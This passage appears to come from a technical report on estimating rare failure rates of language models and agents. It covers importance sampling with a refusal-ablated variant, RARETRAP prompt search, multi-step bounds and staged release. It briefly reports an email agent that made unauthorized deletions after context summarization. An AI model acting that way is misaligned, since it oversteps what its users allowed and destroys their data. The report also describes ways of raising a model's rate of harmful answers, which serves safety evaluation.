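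$$\hat p_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

On average, this estimate equals the original model's failure probability, as long as the variant can produce every harmful output that the original can. A poor variant makes the estimate erratic. Angell and colleagues made their variant by partly removing the internal direction associated with refusing. They then brought it closer to the original by mixing the two models' probabilities at each token and by switching back to the original after a set number of tokens. They used 10 percent of the requests to choose the strength of each adjustment.

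The saving can be large. Suppose the original fails once in 10,000 outputs and the variant half the time. Let $c$ be the standard deviation of the weights $p(y)/q(y)$ among failures, divided by their mean. The relative standard error of the estimate is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1+c^2)-1}{k}}.$$

With $c = 3$ and 500 samples, this is about 20 percent. Plain sampling would need about 250,000 samples for the same precision.

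Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, and most agreed. But at a rate of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 samples contain only one failure on average, and the comparison left out requests whose ordinary samples contained no failures. It therefore could not directly check much smaller estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

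A second experiment supports using the estimates to find risky requests. Angell and colleagues took 100 requests, picked the rewording of each with the highest estimated risk, and drew 100 ordinary samples from the original model. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 5 to 31 percent on Phi-4 and from 11 to 61 percent on Llama 3.1 8B.

The estimate can still be badly wrong without looking uncertain. Suppose 90 percent of the original model's failures are of a kind that the variant produces only once in 10,000 outputs. In that case, 500 samples would miss that kind 95 percent of the time, and the estimate would then be about ten times too low. Mixing in the original model limits the weights, but not enough to solve this for long outputs. If the original contributes half the probability at each token, the largest possible weight for an output of $T$ tokens is $2^T$,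 which is about $10^{30}$ at 100 tokens.

At 256k tokens, the developer would keep each long context fixed and sample only the answer. Averaging the results over randomly chosen requests gives an estimate of the failure rate at that length, although a few unsampled high-risk requests could account for most of the true average. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models without extended reasoning. Their formula for conversations with several turns multiplies the weights for all the turns, but they did not test it.

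### Sequential simulation

RARETRAP, Eshra and colleagues' method of varying the most severe prompts in stages, needs only prompts and responses, not the model's weights. It also searches for rare prompts rather than rare outputs to one prompt.

Its estimate is a product of conditional probabilities. Let $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ be increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, with $F_m$ the target. Then

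$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\prod_{j=2}^{m}P(F_j \mid F_{j-1}), \qquad \hat P = p_0^{\,m-1}\,\frac{n_F}{N}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the fraction of prompts kept at each stage, $N$ is the number of prompts in a stage, and $n_F$ is the number in the last stage that reach the target. Eshra and colleagues used $N = 1{,}000$ and $p_0 = 0.1$, so each later stage starts from the 100 most severe prompts and adds 900 variations. Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event would take six stages and 5,500 prompts, while 5,500 random prompts would have about a 0.5 percent chance of including the event.

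They applied the method to two commercial models, with overlong responses as the target.

| Model and reasoning effort | Target length | Estimated probability | Prompts run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 tokens | 1 in 4,300 | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 tokens | 1 in 3,000 | 3,700 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 tokens | 1 in 76 | 1,900 |

In four other cases where direct sampling was practical, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95 percent interval from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in that comparison.

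The estimated probability of a failure depends heavily on the chosen distribution of prompts. RARETRAP creates prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens from a second model's vocabulary. For Nemotron Nano 9B, changing the second model lowered the estimated probability of an overlong response from 55 percent to 0.9 percent. For Qwen3-14B, doubling the number of random numbers behind each prompt raised the estimated probability of a very repetitive response from 0.04 percent to 1 percent. With half the original number, RARETRAP had produced no estimate after six stages and 5,500 prompts, and some of those stages had not moved the threshold.

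These differences can arise even when the estimator works, because each distribution defines a different probability. But to estimate a failure rate for real 256k requests, a developer needs a way to vary those requests slightly without changing their overall distribution, which random strings do not provide. The method also needs a score with intermediate values. Response length has them, but if an agent either deletes a database or leaves it alone, there may be no moderately severe runs to build on.

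For a failure that takes several steps, the developer can instead bound the chance of each step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) proves that such bounds limit the probability of the whole sequence within a fixed number of attempts if no step can be skipped, no other route to the failure exists, and each bound holds regardless of what has happened before. Suppose a harmful action takes three steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds at most 1 percent of the time. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, the chance of completing all three steps within 100 total attempts is at most about 1 in 10,000. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 8 percent. For long tasks, the hardest condition to defend is that each bound holds after every possible history, because a long history may itself raise the chance of the next step.

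### When to decline to forecast

Sometimes the data do not support any forecast, and the developer should decide in advance what would show this.

A trend that fits the measured points poorly is a poor basis for predicting others. Suppose a model fails 5, 5, 6 and 40 times in 100,000 runs each at context lengths of 8k, 16k, 32k and 64k tokens. The best-fitting power law predicts 2, 5, 14 and 35 failures. If that law were correct, a misfit this large would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time. The law predicts a failure rate of 0.2 percent at 256k, but the rate would be 1.8 percent if it kept growing as fast as it did from 32k to 64k. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends checking the errors for such patterns, which can reveal a changing slope, before using a fit to plan a larger training run.

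The developer should also decline if every plausible trend misses the held-out end by more than sampling error can explain. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) gives an example from model training. Power laws fitted to two training methods captured the overall trend, but one failed within a tenfold extrapolation in compute and the other within thirtyfold. The fits predicted that one method would overtake the other at 4,000 to 5,000 exaflops, but it did so at 200 to 300. If only some trends miss, the developer can drop those and keep the others.

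A known change in what causes failures between the tested and untested conditions is a reason not to forecast, even when the trend fits the data perfectly. The email agent described earlier made unauthorized deletions only after its software had summarized the context. A flat trend fitted to data from before the summary would have passed every check on that data but would not have predicted the deletions. A new tool or training method can make a forecast fail in the same way.

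A developer who declines to make a forecast can still report what the anchor test established, such as an upper bound of 6 percent on the failure rate from 50 runs without a failure. If that bound is too high, the developer can either do more runs at the new length or limit the release to the tested lengths.

### Staged release

A developer can also increase the context limit or the number of users gradually and update the forecast along the way. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose this for new types of system, limiting early use to contain the risk and expanding use on the evidence of safe operation. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), their method gives a conservative lower bound on the probability of operating without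 failure over a limited future period.

Increasing the context length in stages shortens each extrapolation. At 128k, the power law from the earlier example predicts 16 failures per 100,000 queries, and the exponential that reaches 10 percent at 256k predicts 86. If the developer first allows 10,000 queries at 128k, four or more failures would occur 8 percent of the time under the power law and 97 percent of the time under the exponential. If the exponential is correct, the developer would probably discover this after about nine failures, while allowing 10,000 queries directly at 256k would cause about a thousand.

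Operation without failures at one stage is only partial evidence about the next. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much such evidence might count when a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions. They assumed 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter and used the most pessimistic prior consistent with that and their other assumptions. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then counted for as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones. A developer who moves to longer contexts usually has reason to expect more failures, so the earlier evidence may count for even less.

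Increasing the number of queries in stages limits but doesn't eliminate the damage from a failure that testing missed. Suppose the developer starts with 1,000 test runs without a failure and makes each stage ten times as large as the one before. The last column gives the expected number of failures in each stage if there were none earlier and the failure rate is at its 95 percent upper bound.

| Stage | Queries | Clean runs before it | Failures still possible |
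|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 11,000 | 27 |
| 3 | 1 million | 111,000 | 27 |
| 4 | 10 million | 1,111,000 | 27 |

The bound on the failure rate falls at every stage, but the number of queries grows just as fast. Strigini (2021) argues generally that operational testing alone cannot give confidence in safety over a longer period of future operation. For cars, Strigini cites an estimate that showing a fatality rate of about one in 100 million miles would take 275 million miles of driving.

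Around 27 failures may be acceptable if each is a deleted file that the developer can restore from a backup. The developer can then pause, fix the cause and refit the trend with the new data, but only if they notice the failures. If monitoring catches only one in five, the upper bounds in the table are five times higher.

The same plan is much less suitable for a failure that nobody can undo. To keep the upper bound on expected failures below 0.01 per stage, each stage could add only 1/300 as many queries as have already run without a failure, and growing from 1,000 queries to ten million would take about 2,800 stages. The developer would also stop only after the catastrophe had happened, so protection has to come from tests in simulation and from limits on what the model can do.
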